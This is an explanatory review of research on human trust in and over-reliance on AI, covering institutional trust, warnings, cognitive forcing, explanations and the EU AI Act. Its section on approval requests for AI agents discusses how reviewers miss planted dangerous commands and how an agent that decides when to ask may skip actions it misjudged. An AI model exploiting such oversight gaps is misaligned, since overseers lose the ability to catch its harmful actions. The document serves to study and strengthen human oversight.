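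### Trust in whoever runs the system

Rannisto and Vainionpää studied how people in Finland came to trust, or distrust, new public services that use algorithms. In August 2020 they recruited ten people, aged 21 to 66, as the government launched Koronavilkku, an app that warned users of contact with someone who had Covid-19. The participants kept diaries and gave interviews, and most took part again over the next two and a half years. Five more joined in 2022.

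Many participants had trouble saying whether they trusted AI. A retired teacher said, "when things go well, you don't need to think about these things". A theology student thought that some institutions depend so fundamentally on trust that people also trust those institutions' algorithms, unless something causes concern.

When participants did stop to think, they mostly considered who was running the system. Rannisto and Vainionpää call this the agent heuristic. In 2023 they asked five participants about possible uses of AI at Kela, the agency that pays Finnish social benefits. One reasoned that Kela belongs to the government, so any AI it used "should be trustworthy in principle". Another trusted Kela with AI more than she would trust a new private company, because she assumed public bodies test their systems more thoroughly.

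Other people's views also influenced trust. A law student who doubted that Koronavilkku would work signed up after chatting with a neighbour. People could also lose this quiet trust. After one mother noticed that the camera in her child's Pokémon game seemed to focus more on their home than on the Pokémon, she made her child point the phone at a white wall or hand it over to her.

These interviews show how people can extend their trust in an institution to a new system before anyone has evidence about the system itself. They don't show how common this is, because only 15 people took part and the Kela case was fictional. Nobody measured whether the participants accepted wrong outputs. Rannisto worked part-time for Solita, a consultancy that helped develop Koronavilkku, though he says he was not involved in that project.

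Judging an AI system by its operator is sensible if public bodies do test their systems better. The participants assumed this without checking, and it isn't always true. Rannisto and Vainionpää mention the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which automated decisions became a national political issue. Finns also seem to judge "AI" and its operator separately. In a 2023 government survey, only 15% said they trusted AI services, although trust in Finnish public institutions is well above the average for developed countries.

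A larger study is consistent with the interviews. *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-wave survey of 8,806 people in six European countries. People with more political trust, especially in the EU, had more positive attitudes to AI and fewer negative ones. The statistical method can separate differences between people from changes in the same person over time, and the reported effect is a difference between people. It doesn't show that someone whose trust in the EU grows will then think better of AI. Some people may be more trusting in general.

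### When AI costs an institution trust

An institution can also lose some trust by adopting AI. Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, collected 18,758 responses to one-question surveys between July 2020 and April 2021. Some people rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted those in charge of an institution, such as American hospitals, to do what is best for society. Others answered the same question about institutions "that use Artificial Intelligence systems".

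| | No mention of AI | Uses AI | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 | −0.80 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 | −0.42 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 | −0.36 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 | +0.20 |

Tools other than AI also lowered trust in companies. Implicit bias training lowered it by 0.46 points, slightly more than AI did, and even smartphone apps lowered it by 0.23. Some respondents may have wondered why the question mentioned the tool at all.

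To explain the surprising increase for government agencies, Collins and Jones suggest that Americans may trust the government even less than they trust AI. Suppose people average their trust in an institution with their trust in AI, and their trust in AI is about 3.2 on the same scale. Adopting AI would then lower trust in institutions that score above 3.2 and raise it in those that score below. This model predicts all four results to within a quarter of a point, but four averages are too few to test it well.

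On this model, only about half of institutions' standing carries over to AI. Respondents still trusted hospitals with AI more than companies with AI, consistent with the agent heuristic, but the gap between the most and least trusted institutions shrank from 1.48 points to 0.78.

The experiment measured how people react to being told about AI, but people often don't know that they are dealing with it. The safety group that received the West Midlands Police report, for example, didn't know that the police had used Copilot, so it had no reason to trust them less for it. An institution might therefore lose trust only if it announces its use of AI, while people rely on its output equally either way. The data also predate ChatGPT, but the OECD concludes from its 2025 Trust Survey that most people remain sceptical of AI in the public sector.

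### Turning to AI because other people seem worse

People may also use AI because they distrust the alternatives. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this "deferred trust". They gave 55 Colombian psychology and nursing students 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on someone. For each, the students chose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as their guide.

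The students chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28% of the time. In a group of nine mostly factual situations, they chose AI 74% of the time. For three situations where students preferred AI, the researchers trained models to predict who would choose it. Students with less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose AI.

The models predicted poorly, however. On a standard measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.54 and 0.63. They were right about 61% to 71% of the time. If around three-quarters of the students chose AI in these situations, as in the factual group as a whole, guessing "AI" for everyone would have been right more often.

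The result is also hard to interpret because students had to choose exactly one guide. Anyone who thought less of the human options was more likely to choose a machine, even if their opinion of AI was no higher than anyone else's. Similarly, outside the experiment, a patient who can't get a doctor's appointment, or who expects the doctor to be dismissive, might follow a chatbot's advice without much confidence in it. Rising use would then partly reflect how people see their other options.

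This is consistent with the European panel's findings. A person can trust the EU but have little trust in their friends' judgement, and viewing AI favourably is different from choosing it over a particular person.

### From trial use to workplace routine

At work, one person's habit of using AI can become standard procedure. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) describes four stages. People first try AI for occasional tasks, then use it habitually. Workflows and expectations form around the habit, which makes alternatives harder to adopt (path dependency). Finally, the organisation is locked in because people prefer what they know and change has become expensive.

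| Transition | Support offered | What it establishes for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trial use to habit | Microsoft survey of AI use at work | Rapid uptake, but not habit |
| Habit to path dependency | An argument that routines narrow later choices | Conjecture |
| Path dependency to lock-in | People's general preference for the status quo; comparisons with QWERTY keyboards, social media and smartphones | Conjecture, with precedents |

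Microsoft's 2024 survey found that 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI and that 46% of those users had started within the previous six months. With so many new users, the survey can't show much about long-standing habits. The precedents of the keyboard, social media and smartphones are all cases where early patterns lasted, so they can't show how often early patterns disappear.

The most important claim in the sequence for over-reliance is that people move from drafting emails to higher-stakes decisions without adding more oversight. Testing it would require records of what the same workers delegated and checked over many months. The closest evidence the Behavioural Insights Team cites is a survey of 319 knowledge workers, in which those who trusted AI more tended to think less critically. But the survey relied on workers' own descriptions of their thinking, collected at a single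 point in time. The same workers also said they now spent less effort on searching and more on verifying and combining AI output, which suggests that checking is not simply disappearing.

Lock-in would preserve whatever routine came first, including a careful one. If a law firm requires from the start that someone look up every citation, dropping that rule may be as hard as introducing it is at another firm.

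In at least one case, users' habits helped to justify a new default. When Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code, it cited the fact that users approved nearly every action, so new users now start with a setting that reflects how earlier users behaved. This doesn't necessarily lead to more harmful actions, because the automated check may catch more of them than people who approve nearly everything.

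### From one task or system to another

Whether people extend their habit of reliance to unproven AI depends partly on how they form expectations about a new system. In Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju's *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 240 people worked with one simulated assistant on three tasks, in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of the ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

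People carried their expectations of the AI from one task into the next. Those who thought it was 10 percentage points more accurate at the end of one task expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of another. They also delegated more to the AI when they thought it was more accurate.

Part of this link could reflect personality, since an optimist will give high estimates for every task. But the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted people's starting beliefs in the next, though only when the statistical model left out the beliefs they had stated in between. Personality can't easily explain this second link, because the order of the tasks was random.

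Some carry-over between the tasks was reasonable, although Biswas and colleagues treat all of it as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. Participants knew they were dealing with the same assistant but didn't know that the researchers had set its accuracy separately for each task, and a system that does one job well is often better than average at others. The danger is that people carry over too much or correct it too slowly.

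Participants corrected their beliefs slowly, by only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose someone expects 80% accuracy, as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, and then sees six right answers out of ten. They should now expect 70% (14 in 20), but at half the proper rate they would expect 75%. These participants also learned the truth after every round, which rarely happens when someone asks a chatbot for advice.

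People don't treat everything a system does as equally reliable, though. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) exposed people to an AI system that was confidently wrong about either trivia or mathematics, then measured their trust in it on both. Trust differed between the two kinds of question, so participants had at least partly judged the system separately on each.

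Most evidence about transfer between separate AI systems concerns distrust. Biswas and colleagues cite a study by Richardson and colleagues of a "one bad apple" effect, in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites Longoni and colleagues' finding that people generalise more from one AI's failure to other AIs than from one person's failure to other people. In its own experiments, one AI's bad behaviour made people judge AI systems in general more harshly.

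These findings count against Everett and colleagues' principle that trust in AI is specific to the agent, but they don't support the argument about over-reliance. That argument depends on the opposite kind of transfer, in which good experiences with one system make people accept another system's mistakes, and none of these experiments tested for it. If failures affect trust in other systems more than successes do, wide adoption could even make people more cautious, provided they find out about the failures.

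The evidence therefore applies better to a familiar assistant with a new function than to a new product from an unknown company. The familiar case is still a large part of the problem, because companies often introduce AI under names that people already use. Someone who has relied on Google for years can come to believe an AI Overview just by continuing to use the same page, without transferring trust from another AI system.

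### The missing comparison over time

The claim that adopting AI makes society rely too much on automated trust signals is about change over time. The obvious test is to measure how many wrong outputs a population accepts before and after a system arrives. No study appears to have done this for AI search, public services or a workforce.

Some research partly addresses this question. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) uses monthly Wikipedia data from December 2023 to December 2024, which spans the launch of AI Overviews, but it measures where readers went, not what they believed. Rannisto and Vainionpää followed the same people for up to two and a half years, but they started when Koronavilkku launched, so they had no earlier measurements. The six-country panel surveyed the same respondents again but asked about attitudes.

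A public agency could provide the missing evidence when it introduces a system in some offices before others. Kela would have many opportunities to do this, since it aims to automate 70% to 80% of its work in the long term. Researchers could plant harmless errors in practice files at every office, once before any office gets the system and again a year later, and check whether staff in the early offices come to catch fewer errors than staff elsewhere. They could then repeat the test with a second, unfamiliar system to see whether the reliance had spread.

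## What reduces over-reliance

If an agency finds that its staff accept too many wrong AI outputs, it could warn them, tell them where the system fails, make them think before they act on its advice, or make the advice easier to check. A fair test of any of these remedies measures how many wrong outputs people accept, how many right outputs they reject, and how much time they spend.

A remedy for over-reliance can make people's decisions worse if it makes them reject more of a system's outputs without helping them spot the wrong ones. If a system is right 90% of the time and a warning makes people reject 10 more of every 100 outputs, regardless of whether they are right, then on average nine of those 10 will be right and one will be wrong.

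A remedy that lowers accuracy can still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong output is much more harmful than rejecting a right one. A lawyer who doubts a real citation loses a few minutes, but one who files an invented citation may lose the case. Even so, the most useful remedies help people tell right outputs from wrong ones, as payment with feedback did in Shaw and Nave's experiment.

### Warnings about error

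In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments with 616 participants. Participants played clinicians classifying tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. For the first 60 samples, an AI system's recommendation appeared above each picture. It was right for 50 samples and wrong for ten, all of which had a fairly close split of 60% to 40%. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

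In the first experiment, some participants learned that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest got no figure. In the other two experiments, the warning said only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample the AI got wrong.

| Experiment and group | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
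|---|---|---|
| 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: given no figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: never had the AI's advice | 4% | 6% |

The warnings didn't noticeably increase under-reliance. When the AI was right, every group with AI advice made errors on only 1% to 2% of samples. But the samples were easy to classify, so even suspicious participants had little reason to reject correct advice. Warnings might do more harm in tasks where people can't work out the answer themselves.

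The reduction in over-reliance is less certain, because the same general warning worked well in the second experiment but made no reliable difference in the third while the AI was on. With the two experiments pooled, error rates were about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. Vicente and Matute advise developers to emphasise a system's error rate more than its accuracy, but the group told the AI was "20% wrong" did not differ reliably from the group told it was "80% correct".

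The researchers argue that the warning in the third experiment still protected people once the AI was off. Their reason is that the warned group no longer did reliably worse than people who had never had the AI's advice, while the unwarned group did. But the evidence for this protection is weak, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably from each other.

A general warning may do so little partly because people already know what it says. In the third experiment, participants without a warning estimated that 19% of the recommendations were wrong, and those with one estimated 20%. Both groups were close to the true figure of 17%, yet they still followed about a third of the wrong recommendations. A warning to look again whenever the colours were nearly balanced would have told them which recommendations to check, but none of the experiments tested one.

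The people without AI advice also did better overall, misclassifying about two of the first 60 samples, compared with about four for people with advice. When people can do a task this well alone, withholding the advice works better than warning them about it.

### Disclosing a system's limitations

Developers can show users how a system fails, which gives them more detail than a general warning. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 UK adults in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. Each participant saw an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions, with scores for melanoma risk and the prediction's reliability, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. For each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy. The best 10% of estimators could earn a bonus.

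Beforehand, one group saw no examples of the system's predictions. A second saw confident predictions, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of a lesion could change the prediction a great deal.

Only the fifth group's ratings of individual cases differed reliably from those of the group without examples, and only on some measures of calibration. The introduction accounted for about 3% of the variation in how closely people's trust ratings matched the system's performance. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases.

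Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with the system mattered most, because the set of cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in calibration. This probably overstates how much people learned from the cases, since the set explained only about 6% of the variation in their trust ratings. Someone who rated every prediction at 70% would look well calibrated if the system was right about 70% of the time in their set, and badly calibrated if it did much worse. Their calibration would depend on the set even if they hadn't noticed any difference in how well the system performed.

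The study measured ratings and did not ask people to act on the predictions, so it can't show whether disclosure changed over-reliance or under-reliance. Such a disclosure is also hard to use, because knowing that blur can cause errors helps someone who can retake a blurry photograph but doesn't tell them whether a particular prediction about a lesion is wrong.

### Making people think before they accept

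Interface designers use the term "cognitive forcing" for features that make a person think about a decision while making it. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a required pause interrupts a quick judgement. The simplest version for an AI system makes the user give an answer before seeing the system's. If the two answers differ, the user has a specific reason to reconsider.

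In the original experiment with AI advice, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

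| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed its choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right: picked the right ingredient (implied) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| All questions: picked the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed. The paper doesn't report accuracy on the questions the AI got right, but the other figures imply that it fell by about five points. This loss nearly cancelled out the gain on wrong advice, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. If people's accuracy on right and wrong advice stayed the same, forcing would lower overall accuracy with a system that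 was right more than about 80% of the time. These estimates are rough because they come from rounded averages, and people might behave differently with a better system.

The three kinds of forcing did not differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. But waiting added 30 seconds per question, which is a lot when the whole study took an average of 15 minutes for 26 questions, or about 35 seconds each.

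*To Trust or to Think* reports that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, and warns that it could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The evidence for this is mixed. On the full task of picking an ingredient and its best replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved reliably when the AI was wrong. But when the AI was wrong about the ingredient, both groups got better at picking the right one by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

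Answering before seeing the system's answer is practical when it takes a few seconds. To do this with a summary of a long transcript, users would have to read the transcript, which is the work they wanted to avoid. The method also fails when the user and the system make the same mistake. Someone who thinks the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs ten cents, and then sees a chatbot say the same, will probably feel more certain of the wrong answer.

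Longer tasks need a less demanding kind of cognitive forcing. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested questions about an AI system's plan for a piece of writing. Their 214 participants worked through five tasks, including an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article. For each task, they saw a plan and a finished draft and judged whether these were ready to use. One group then had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed. A second group chose the most important step and said what would happen if it failed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then judged the plan and draft again.

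The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the work feel more demanding. Asking both questions gave no extra benefit and may have done harm. But in separate interviews with 12 people, users thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a company that asked its users which design to choose might pick the less effective one.

This is evidence that a short question can help even after someone has seen the output, but the study was better suited to measuring over-reliance than under-reliance. Three of the five tasks contained a planted error, and one of the two without errors was a short warm-up. Participants could also earn a bonus for good feedback, which may have encouraged them to look for faults. In ordinary work, where most plans may be sound, the same question would more often take time without finding an error, and it might lead people to change parts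 that were already right.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI systems performed together. One reason is that many explanations take as much effort to check as the task takes to do, so users have little reason to read them closely.

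*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system. Some saw explanations that highlighted the system's route. On hard mazes, tracing this route took much less effort than finding one, and people who saw the explanations accepted fewer wrong answers. Easy mazes were already quick to solve, and the explanations made little difference.

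This fits the earlier calculation, where cutting a check from 20 minutes to one makes it worthwhile at error rates above 1 in 240 instead of 1 in 12. An explanation that makes checking faster lets people find errors without becoming more suspicious in general, so they need not reject more correct outputs. It can also save time.

If every statement in ChatGPT's summary had come with a transcript page reference, Aarons, the New Mexico lawyer, could have checked a few and found that the witnesses weren't in the transcript. A paragraph explaining why the testimony mattered would not have helped, because the system could write one equally well about invented testimony. But page references only help people who open them, and in Pew's browsing data, people clicked a source on just 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary. The verification button that Liao and Sundar tested goes further by putting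 the check next to the answer.

### Fewer requests for approval

Developers of AI agents have to decide when an agent should ask a person for approval during a long task. Asking about every action gives the person the most control in theory, but in Anthropic's experiment, the share of planted dangerous commands that testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more approval prompts.

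If repetition caused that decline, a system that asked only about suspicious actions could do better. As long as it passed on at least 29% of the dangerous commands (5 divided by 17), a person who stayed as alert as the early testers would catch more of them than someone who had to approve every action. The improvement might still be modest, since such a person would catch only about 14% of all dangerous commands if the system passed on 80%.

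Asking people to review only the riskier actions may also make them look harder, because each check is more likely to find something. Suppose ten of 1,000 actions are dangerous and a filter picks out 50 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones. The chance that a request concerns a dangerous action rises from 1% to 16%, and people save the time they would have spent on the other 950 actions. Requests can also concern decisions that people are better able to judge, such as the plans that Claude Code users often rejected.

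The drawback is that the person now relies on whatever chooses the cases. In this example, two dangerous actions go ahead without anyone seeing them. The person may take the silence to mean that nothing is wrong, as students in the flight task did when their aid failed to announce an event. If the agent decides when to ask, it will be least likely to ask about actions it has wrongly judged safe.

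Someone has to inspect a random sample of unflagged actions to estimate how many dangerous ones the filter misses, because reviewing flagged actions can't reveal that. By the same 3/*n* rule that applies to a run of clean outputs, if 300 sampled actions have no problems, the company can conclude only that the rate of dangerous actions among the unflagged ones is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 problem-free actions. A company could assign this audit to a separate team with time to do it properly, so that ordinary users are interrupted less.

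### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit decisions and public benefits. Under Article 14, providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

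Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Separate verification could work better than pairing people did in Skitka's flight task, where partners watched the same screen and made as many errors as people working alone.

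None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for most systems that are high-risk because of how organisations use them, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Even then, the rules probably wouldn't cover a lawyer who used a general chatbot as Aarons did.

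One objection to the clause on automation bias is that awareness alone changes little. The students in the flight task and the people whom Vicente and Matute warned all knew that their aid could fail, and many still followed its wrong advice. The objection doesn't apply to the wider duty of effective oversight, which a provider could satisfy with page references or a well-placed question. A deployer could also train staff or hold them accountable, which reduced some errors in the flight simulations.

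The greater weakness is that the law does not specify how well the overseer must perform. Vicente and Matute cite legal scholars who complain that current legislation sets no specific criteria for adequate supervision. An organisation could give its staff a short course on automation bias, record that they attended and never find out how many wrong outputs they approve. Planting harmless errors in practice cases would measure this directly, and also counting the correct outputs that staff reject would make the test more useful.

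Without such a test, a person may be there mainly to take the blame. RMIT Vietnam's *Living safely with AI* describes this danger using the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Its example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, although investigators found serious failures in both the automated system and the driver's attention.

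### Whether calibrated trust is the right goal

All these remedies aim at calibrated reliance. Some researchers think this goal leaves out whose interests the system serves. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, imagine a health insurer that uses an AI system to predict customers' future illnesses and raises premiums for those it considers high-risk. Even if independent agencies have certified the system, a customer could reasonably distrust it, because the insurer profits from overestimating the risk.

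Paaßen and colleagues use "healthy distrust" to mean a justified, careful or negative stance towards how an organisation uses an AI system in a particular setting. It can begin as a feeling that something is wrong, before the person can explain why.

Calibration can address part of the insurer example. If the insurer's incentive leads to inflated predictions, the system is right less often, and a customer should rely on it less. But accurate predictions could also harm the customer, who might object to the insurer using them at all. Getting better at spotting wrong predictions wouldn't resolve that objection. The customer also doesn't choose whether to rely on the system, since the insurer sets the premium either way.

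Distrust has the same drawback as a general warning. Paaßen and colleagues cite the psychologist Ruth Mayo, who calls a distrustful mindset a "double-edged sword" because it makes people disbelieve true information as well as false. They accept that healthy distrust could lead people to use AI too little, but argue that delaying many current uses is justified. They also acknowledge that many people lack the knowledge to judge when to distrust AI, or have to accept its decisions regardless. A doctor can use experience with other patients to question an AI diagnosis, but most patients don't have that experience. For people who lack the knowledge or the choice, regulation may help more than advice to be sceptical.

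In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that many decisions have no right answer against which to calibrate trust. Their example is a hiker who reaches a fork in the path as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter. The hiker takes that path, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust in the tool was well calibrated about distance, but waiting, turning back or asking a more experienced hiker might have been better than taking either path.

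The paper distinguishes "small-world" problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known, from "large-world" problems, where even the goals may be unclear. Calibrated trust suits small-world problems because someone can tell whether the output was correct. In a large-world problem, talking to an AI system may change what the user wants, and therefore the standard for judging its advice. Benk and Sokol therefore want AI systems to help people work out their goals and options as well as recommend a choice. They concede that people will find it hard to call a decision good if it ends badly, for example in a head injury, and they don't claim that trust is irrelevant.

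Their argument limits what error rates from experiments can show, but those rates still matter because large decisions often depend on small facts. The safety group in the West Midlands faced a large-world question when it had to decide whether to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv's supporters, and no experimenter could have marked an answer as correct. But the police report cited a match, and checking the fixture list would have answered the small-world question of whether Maccabi had ever played it.
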